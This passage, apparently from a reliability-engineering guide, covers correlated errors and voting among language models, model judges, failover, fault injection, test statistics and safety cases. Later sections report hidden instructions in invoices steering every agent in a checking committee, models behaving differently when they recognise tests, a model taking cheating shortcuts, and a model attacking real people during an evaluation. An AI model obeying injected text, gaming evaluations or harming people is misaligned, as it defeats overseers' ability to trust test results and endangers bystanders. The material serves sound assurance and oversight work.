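A different model helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, which would produce some agreement even between unrelated models. But models from the same company, or with the same basic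 design, agreed more often. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for accuracy, since two good models will agree often just by being right. In its simplest form, the measure is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

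Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on about 81% of them if they were independent. If they agree on 90% instead, their similarity is 0.46, where zero means they agree no more often than independent models would.

A designer can't predict how well a larger group of models will do from measures of pairs alone. Suppose three models answer 1,000 questions. Each is wrong on 100, and each pair is wrong together on 20, always with the same wrong answer. If the three pairs fail on different questions, a majority vote is wrong on 60. If all three models fail on the same 20 questions, the vote is wrong on only those 20, but no model answers them correctly.

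Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore measured how often every model in a group is wrong, which limits any vote, as it did for the object detectors. On a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 5.2%. The best single model scored 83.6%, so even a perfect way of choosing among the 67 could add at most 11.2 percentage points. Question format mattered a great deal. On 79 science questions with answer options, the models never all failed on the same question. When Chen removed the options and had the models write their own answers, all of them failed on 10 of the 79. With options, at least one model in a large group will often guess right, which makes the group look more diverse than it is.

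In practice, voting usually falls well short of the limit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Picking models for their differences helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups chosen for diversity with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, for example 3.2 per 100 questions instead of 4.6 on one benchmark. The largest reduction, on a very hard test, came with 5.5 more unanswered questions per 100 and slightly fewer correct answers. Diversity helped there mainly by leaving more questions without an agreed answer,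 which is still useful if the system can escalate them.

Closely related models should not each get a full vote. *Hidden Clones* (2026) shows that a large family of models with almost identical errors provides about one vote's worth of information, yet can outvote all the other models. The paper proposes voting within each family first and then between families. This helps most when the families differ in size.

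### Language models as judges

Designers often use another language model to check answers, because people are slow and expensive. Such a judge tends to accept the mistakes it would make itself. Kim and colleagues graded models using other models' answers as the answer key, and found that each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

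Goel and colleagues tested nine judges and found that all gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Meta Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Adding judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that n judges are worth as

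n / (1 + (n−1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With φ at 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.2 votes, and no number of judges with that correlation can be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included sentences on which people disagree. Some of the judges' "errors" may therefore be defensible readings. This makes their accuracy look worse than it would on questions with clear answers, but it doesn't explain why the judges erred together so often.

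More recent models show a similar pattern. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models, including Claude Opus 5, classified students' difficulties in 100 samples from mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models agreed with each other at 0.76 to 0.78 but with human experts at only 0.52 to 0.60. Their majority vote agreed with the experts at 0.57, no better than the best single model.

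Choosing judges from different companies is common advice, but Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found little benefit. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

Suppose each judge accepts 20% of false claims:

| Pair of judges | False claims that both accept |
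|---|---|
| Independent errors | 4.0% |
| Same family, ρ = 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different families, ρ = 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Different families, but the second judge accepts 24% | 9.2% |
| Same family, but both judges accept only 15% | 6.8% |

The two correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured by reading verdicts from the models' internal activity. In that test, pairing models from different families only slightly reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, it raised the share from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the example, a more accurate pair from one family does better than a less accurate pair from two families.

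The grower can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The grower gives each judge two claims separately: that an invoice is for more than €500, and that it is for €500 or less. If both judges accept both claims, they have made the same error, because one of the claims must be false. The check misses a shared error when both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one.

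Agreement can also be much better evidence for one verdict than for another. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) had four AI systems search company filings for a certain kind of loan condition. When all four reported the condition, other models that read the full filing confirmed it in 138 of 140 cases. When all four reported none, those models still found the condition in 16 of 220 cases. Of the filings that contained the condition, an estimated one in eight were missed by all four systems. None of the 16 misses came from overlooking a clause in the systems' input, so a fifth system with the same input would probably have missed the condition too.

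### Answers with no majority

Voting requires answers that can match. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) adds "no consensus" as a possible result and excludes completely open-ended requests, such as writing a poem. For short free-form answers, a language model can do the matching. *D-Mem* (2026) has a model compare three answers by meaning, so that "Jan 2023" matches "January 2023". If at least two match, the model must copy one of them word for word, which keeps it from blending them into a new answer. If all three differ, it reports no consensus. The matching model is part of the voter, so the designer should test it on pairs of answers that look alike but differ in substance, such as "pay within 30 days" and "pay after 30 days".

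Longer answers can all be correct yet differ so much that none wins a majority. *DIANOIA* (2026) points out that correct programs can be written in many ways, which splits the vote. Voting over five samples improved results by only 2 percentage points on one programming test and half a point on another. It is better to run the candidate programs on test cases and compare what they do.

If no such test exists, the designer can sometimes vote on the decisions inside an answer. Three plans for the tomato season will never match word for word, but the system can extract the planting date, the variety and the number of plants from each and vote on those. It should then select a whole plan that fits the winning decisions. The designer can also train a model to read all the candidates and produce a final answer. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) does this to recover correct answers that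 only a minority of samples contain.

Letting the models discuss their answers to reach a majority gives up the independence that makes a vote useful. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 failed debates between models. In 65 of them, the models had reinforced each other's mistakes. In another 17, the correct answer came up during the debate but was not selected. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often debate helps. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges, no debate did better than its strongest member alone.

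### Switch to another provider

Most users reach language models over the Internet, so a provider's outage stops every system that depends on that provider. Reliability can matter more than price. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that an openly available model would be cheapest for their million steps, but they used GPT-4.1 mini because OpenAI's service was more reliable than the open model's host.

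Failover means sending requests to a second provider when the first doesn't answer. If the first is available 99.5% of the time and the second 99%, the expected outage falls from 44 hours a year to about 26 minutes, assuming they fail independently and switching is perfect. The two may fail together if they rent computers from the same data centre or if the grower reaches both through one intermediary.

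Some openly available models run at several providers, so the grower can switch providers without changing models. Switching to a different model can change the error rate, and a voting rule that suited the first model may be too weak for the second. With k = 4, a model that is right 99% of the time gets about one step in 96 million wrong. With the same k, a fallback model that is right 94% of the time gets about one step in 60,000 wrong, and the grower would need k = 7 to restore the original reliability. The grower should test the fallback model in advance and store a separate k for it.

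A missing model also weakens a vote between models. If one of three is unavailable, the system shouldn't replace it by sampling another model twice, because that model's two answers could then form a majority on their own. Instead, the system can require the remaining two models to agree and escalate the question if they don't.

A provider that returns fluent wrong answers will not trigger failover. One remedy is to mix a few questions with known answers into the ordinary work and switch providers if the model starts getting them wrong.

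### Groups with faulty or compromised agents

When language-model agents exchange messages instead of answering separately, one faulty or compromised agent can mislead the others. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of these agents often tolerated more Byzantine members than the classical limit of just under a third. On school mathematics problems, they still reached consensus when six of seven agents were malicious.

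This is consistent with the classical bound, which applies to participants who can judge an order only by what others say about it. An agent that can work out a sum itself has another source of information, so it can reject six wrong answers. It couldn't do that if asked what a supplier told another agent by phone.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) addresses the harder case where an agent can't tell good messages from bad ones. It criticises methods that give more weight to confident agents, because a compromised agent can lie about its confidence. In its experiments, earlier methods collapsed when some agents were Byzantine, while its own method, which also restricts which agents can communicate with each other, preserved the honest agents' performance.

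*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the classical guarantees don't apply to groups of language-model agents at all, because the models behave unpredictably and the number of compromised agents can grow as harmful instructions spread. The second reason is stronger, because the classical methods already allow for compromised agents that behave unpredictably. Unpredictability is still a problem among honest agents, since two of them can answer the same question differently. A designer can reduce this problem by using the models only to produce proposals and having ordinary software count the votes and enforce the message rules.

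The spread of harmful instructions is harder to deal with, because every agent may read the same text. Suppose five agents check each invoice before the grower pays it, and 10% of invoices are fraudulent. Half of the fraudulent ones contain a hidden instruction that makes all five agents approve. The agents judge all other invoices independently, each approving 10% of the fraudulent ones and 90% of the genuine ones. If all five agents approve an invoice, the chance that it is fraudulent is 8.6%. If only four approve, the chance is less than one in 10,000, because a hidden instruction would have made the fifth agent approve too. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows more generally that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality when agents' errors are more closely linked on bad proposals than on good ones.

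Using different models still offers some protection, because an instruction that takes over one may fail on another. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that committees have made model judges more resistant to instructions hidden in the text they assess, but adds that models with overlapping training data can't be fully independent. The grower can also give the agents different evidence, for example by showing one only the delivery records and not the invoice. If a model misbehaved deliberately, its copies' failures could not be assumed independent, because every copy could misbehave at once.

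### Compare the cost with one stronger model

Voting multiplies the number of calls, so the designer should check whether the same money would buy a better model. Suppose a small model costs 1 unit per call and is right 99% of the time, while a large one costs 10 units and is right 99.9% of the time. The last column adds 100 difficult steps, on which the small model is right only 40% of the time and the large one is still right 99.9% of the time.

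| Arrangement | Cost per step | Wrong steps in a million | Wrong steps with 100 difficult ones included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, one sample | 1 | 10,000 | 10,059 |
| Small model, lead of three | 3.1 | 1 | 78 |
| Large model, one sample | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Large model, lead of two | 20 | 1 | 1 |

On uniform steps, the small model with voting is as reliable as the large model with voting and costs less than a sixth as much. When the difficult steps are included, the small model with voting still makes far fewer errors than one call to the large model, but it has almost no chance of finishing without an error.

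For harder questions, the evidence favours a single strong model over a mixed vote. Chen tested every group of three from 15 models. On average, a majority vote scored 10 percentage points lower than the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points lower on easier ones. Two weak models can outvote a strong one. When Chen mixed only models of similar quality, three votes from different models beat three samples of the best one by an average of 2.7 points. In *SLMJury*, the best jury of three beat the best single judge by 0.06 points but needed three times as many calls.

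Escalation is often a better use of money than sending every question to every model. If three samples of the small model cost 3 units, the large model costs 10, and the system escalates 20% of questions, the average cost is 5 units, half the price of always using the large model. Chen tested such a system with GPT-5 nano, which was right 74.8% of the time with five samples, and Claude Opus 4.8, which was right 92.1% of the time. Escalating the questions where GPT-5 nano's samples disagreed gave accuracy 11.4 points higher than escalating random questions at the same cost. Ding found that a similar scheme did worse than always using the smaller model, because the larger model was more expensive and more consistent but no more accurate.

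## Judge whether the assembled system has earned trust

An assessor has to decide whether a finished system is good enough for its job. The designer's calculations predict how it should behave, and the assessor looks for evidence that it does. For the greenhouse's gas shut-off, with its three sensors, two gateways and one valve, the procedure could be:

1. State the claim and the operating conditions, for example: "When gas reaches the alarm level, the valve closes within a second at least 99 times in 100, between 0 and 40 degrees, with the present firmware."
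2. List the single points of failure. The valve is one, and so is any component that chooses between the gateways.
3. Look for shared causes. The copies may have the same power supply, firmware, installer or password.
4. Test detection and switching by causing failures on purpose.
5. Test the whole system under the conditions in the claim.
6. Monitor the system in use, and withdraw the claim if the results stop supporting it.

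Stating the claim takes more work if a component uses machine learning. In *No Trust without regulation!*, Terrier (2023) points out that engineers can trace a value in a conventional program back to a requirement, but generally can't do this for a setting in a neural network. Terrier therefore treats the description of the operating conditions as a key part of the specification. Designers can also make a system easier to assess. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that accurate reliability analysis is practical only if few components need individual modelling and their failures interact in simple ways.

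### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1−p)ⁿ. The assessor wants to know how large p could be before such a clean record became surprising, and usually draws the line at a 5% chance:

(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n (the 3 rounds −ln 0.05, which is 2.996). Supporting a claimed failure rate of p therefore takes about 3/p such trials.

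| Claimed failure rate | Clean testing needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 leaks | 300 trials | 5 hours, at one a minute |
| 1 in 10,000 leaks | 30,000 trials | 3 weeks, at one a minute |
| 1 in 100 million per hour | 300 million hours | 34,000 years |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years |

The rule applies only if the trials resemble real use. The grower could release a little gas 300 times in one afternoon and see the valve close every time. But the shared power supply in the earlier example fails only twice a year, so it would probably be working during all 300 trials. The grower would have to spread the trials over a year or test the response to a power cut separately.

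A system also has to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. One with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure, while one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance. An assessor who accepts one failure needs about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000. If engineers repair the fault behind that failure, the count should start again, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

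Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar limit with a different argument. They consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and updates by Bayes' rule. After t hours without a failure, this observer gives the program a t/(t + s) chance of surviving another s hours. A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify only 50% confidence that the program will survive the next thousand. For a thousand hours of testing to justify 50% confidence in a million hours without a failure, the observer must have almost believed the program could run that long before testing it.

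Testing several copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that should fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. With 10,000 copies running, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Testers can rarely run more than ten copies because such systems are so expensive.

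But these targets aren't absurd. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

### Why component figures are not a shortcut

Engineers could instead measure each component and calculate the reliability of the whole. Butler and Finelli work through this for three versions of a program and a voter that compares their outputs. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the program runs once a second. Supporting that figure takes 3 million clean runs of each version, or 35 days. If the versions fail independently, at least two fail on the same run with probability 3 × 10⁻¹², so the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Supporting that figure by testing the whole system would take about 32,000 years.

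Nearly all of the claimed reliability therefore comes from the assumption of independence. Without it, the three versions could fail in overlapping pairs, and the probability of a system failure within an hour could be anything from zero to about 0.5%. (Butler and Finelli give a looser upper limit of about 1%.)

Testing can't confirm that the versions fail independently at this level of reliability. The system fails whenever two versions fail together, so it fails at least as often as the pair most likely to fail together. To show that the system fails less than once in a billion hours, the assessor must show that every pair fails together less often than that, which takes as long as testing the system itself.

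When failure rates are very low, experiments can occasionally disprove that versions fail independently, but they can't establish it. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, a given pair would fail together once in 10 billion hours, but suppose joint failures actually happen once in 10 million. A hundred years of testing would have a 92% chance of revealing none. An assessor who took that result as proof of independence would overstate the system's reliability about 300-fold. Knight and Leveson could reject independence because their students' programs failed together often enough to count.

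Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that physical breakdowns are independent if the components have separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation and good shielding. They don't extend this assumption to design faults, which come from human reasoning.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend making the doubt about an assumption part of the calculation. If A stands for the assumptions, then

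P(failure) ≤ P(failure if A holds) + P(A does not hold).

Suppose the calculation gives a failure probability of one in 100 million, and the assessor is 99.9% sure of the assumptions. The assessor can then claim a failure probability no lower than about one in 1,000. Better evidence for the assumptions would lower that figure, but further improving the components would not.

A practical response is to demand less of any one piece of software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms have to provide any further reliability required. Civil aviation used guidelines on good development practice rather than a numerical demonstration of software reliability. Littlewood and Strigini thought these guidelines fell far short of providing the assurance needed.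 The general safety standard IEC 61508 is an attempt to accommodate both views. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it recommends statistical testing, most strongly for the most critical software, but notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### Cause failures on purpose

Real failures are too rare to provide much evidence about detection and switching. Engineers therefore introduce faults deliberately and record how the system responds, a method called fault injection.

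| Injected fault | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Cut the power to one gateway | How long the other takes to take over, and whether it has the current state |
| Drop, delay or repeat radio messages | False alarms, missed deadlines and orders carried out twice |
| Flip a bit in memory | Whether the program crashes, gives a wrong result or carries on correctly |
| Make one sensor send a plausible wrong value | Whether the vote masks it and the system reports the sensor |
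| Replace one AI model's answer with a fluent wrong one | Whether the voter or checker rejects it |

Suppose engineers inject 800 faults into the pair of gateways to estimate coverage. In 300 cases, the fault has no effect because it lands in memory that the program never reads. These cases don't test detection, so the engineers exclude them. The system handles 490 of the other 500 correctly, which gives an estimated coverage of 98%.

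The estimate is uncertain because it depends on only ten mishandled faults. If the true coverage were 96.6%, the engineers would still see ten or fewer in 5% of such experiments, so 96.6% is the 95% lower bound. If each gateway has a 99% chance of working throughout a mission, the coverage formula gives the pair a failure probability of 5 in 10,000 for 98% coverage and nearly 8 in 10,000 for 96.6%. Even if the system had handled all 500 faults, the 3/n rule would give a lower bound of only 99.4%.

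This uncertainty doesn't include the choice of faults, which can matter more. Suppose 400 of the 500 were crashes and 100 were plausible wrong values, because crashes are easier to inject:

| Kind of fault | Injected | Handled | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 400 | 398 | 99.5% |
| Plausible wrong value | 100 | 92 | 92% |
| Total | 500 | 490 | 98% |

If half of the faults in real use are wrong values, coverage is about 95.8%, and the pair fails nearly twice as often as originally estimated. Injecting thousands more crashes would only narrow the margin of error around a wrong estimate. The engineers should instead weight each kind of fault by how often it occurs in service, and inject more of the kinds that the system handles badly. Neither step helps with a kind of fault that nobody thought to inject.

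### Write the argument down

A safety case brings this evidence together. *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* (Putzer and Wozniak, 2020) defines the more general assurance case as a convincing, structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough. A common form has a claim at the top, evidence at the bottom and arguments that connect them. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) says such a case should cover at least what the system is and where it will operate, how much trust it needs, whether it deserves that trust at the start, and whether it will still deserve it as conditions, threats and failures change.

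Suppose the grower uses two different neural networks to look for blight and treats a plant if either reports it. The top claim is that the system misses at most 1% of diseased leaves, in this greenhouse, in daylight, with the current versions of both networks.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The networks rarely miss the same leaf | Of 2,000 leaves with confirmed blight, each network missed 100 and both missed 10, so the 95% bound on joint misses is 0.85% | The test leaves were easier than those in use |
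| Alarms reach the grower | All 3,000 test alarms arrived, so the bound on lost alarms is 0.1% | The tests took place on a day with a good phone signal |
| The evidence still applies | The software rejects other versions of the networks, and a specialist checks a sample each month | The light or the disease changes between checks |

The two bounds add up to 0.95%, just within the claim. Each holds with 95% confidence, so the assessor can be at least 90% confident that both hold. The argument doesn't rely on independence, under which the assessor would have expected only five joint misses. Bloomfield and colleagues also advise against assuming independence and recommend estimating the correlation from experiments where possible.

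The table's last column is its most useful part because a reviewer can challenge each entry separately. If all the test photographs date from July, for instance, the top claim fails for December, however good the other evidence is.

AI developers have begun to write arguments of this kind about their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case about misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) in eight numbered claims. One claim is that severe, unknown misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and the report supports this partly with tests of the models. It also lists as a limitation that models may recognise these tests more often than the company believes.

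### Updates, drift and unmarked mistakes

Evidence about one version of a model does not automatically apply to the next. An engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* described colleagues who gave a $5 million underwater vehicle more autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. The vehicle went off course after its third obstacle and had to be stopped with its kill switch.

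Another interviewee, a software architect for driver-assistance systems, has a target of one failure in 100 million hours. A million cars that each drove for an hour a day would accumulate the 300 million failure-free hours needed in 300 days, but the manufacturer would probably update the software in the meantime. The architect therefore plans to collect the evidence over four or five releases. This is sensible, but it depends on how similar the releases are, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that software products have no convincing measure of similarity. The architect also said that the field lacks the tools and methods to make such assurance cases.

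Inputs can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose the specialist in the blight example collects 100 diseased leaves each month and counts how many the system misses. If four or more misses trigger a review, a system that misses 1% will cause a needless review in about 2% of months. If the miss rate rises to 5%, it will trigger a review in 74% of months. Small samples are much less useful for rare failures. If a failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, someone who checks 100 outputs a month will take ten months on average to find the first failure.

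All of these counts assume that somebody can recognise a failure. The "8 out of 10 correct" problem, in which nothing marks the wrong outputs, therefore affects the assessor as well as the user. If reviewers notice a share s of the wrong answers, then n trials without a visible failure support a bound of only

3/(sn).

If reviewers catch only half of the mistakes, the assessor needs twice as many trials as if they caught them all. More trials won't help with a kind of mistake that reviewers never catch. The assessor can estimate s, the share of mistakes reviewers catch, by planting known mistakes in the work they review, although these may be easier to spot than the model's own.

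The interviewee who described the problem, a development lead in airline crew planning, thinks it's important to keep measuring outcomes. This works best when results come quickly, as when an airline reassigns crews during a disruption. It works less well for monthly planning, where results take weeks, and it doesn't protect anyone if the first bad outcome is a catastrophe.

### Models that recognise a test

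Unlike a relay, which behaves the same way on a test bench as in service, a language model may work out that it is being tested and behave differently. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Monitors typically read a model's written reasoning, which is also where the model may mention that it suspects a test.

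In the worst case, a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, so only the tests it doesn't recognise count as evidence. If it recognises 96% of 30,000 clean trials, the other 1,200 support a bound of one failure in 400, rather than the one in 10,000 that all 30,000 would support. This bound may be too pessimistic, because a model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. It may also be too optimistic, because the unrecognised tests may differ from real work in other ways.

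Experiments differ on the size and direction of the effect. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test moved the results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose moved them substantially in the other. A model may therefore do badly in a test because it has misunderstood what the testers want.

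peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect in the more worrying direction. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The comparison used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

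Developers' own reports don't yet settle whether a system has earned trust. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of its audit transcripts, Anthropic linked Mythos 5.2's recognition of a test to a concrete choice the model made, but gave little or no estimate of how that recognition changed the model's behaviour. An assessor needs that estimate to correct the test results.

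Models can also mistake reality for a test. During a UK AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says it believes nothing is real. Bad behaviour in a test the model recognises therefore counts against it more than good behaviour counts in its favour.

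Five clean records from copies of one model are little better evidence than one, because the copies will probably recognise the same tests. The assessor can run the same task with and without signs that it is a test, and can measure whether the model recognises the test as well as how it behaves. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) measured both recognition and behaviour in four models that worked as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory.

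Where the design allows it, it is better to base the claim on a part that can't detect a test. Suppose ordinary software limits the purchasing agent to €500 a week. The assessor can replace the agent with a program that tries every way it can to overspend, including split orders, false dates and repeated requests. If the limit holds, the evidence applies even if the real agent behaves differently when tested, though it covers only spending, not whether the agent orders the right fertiliser.
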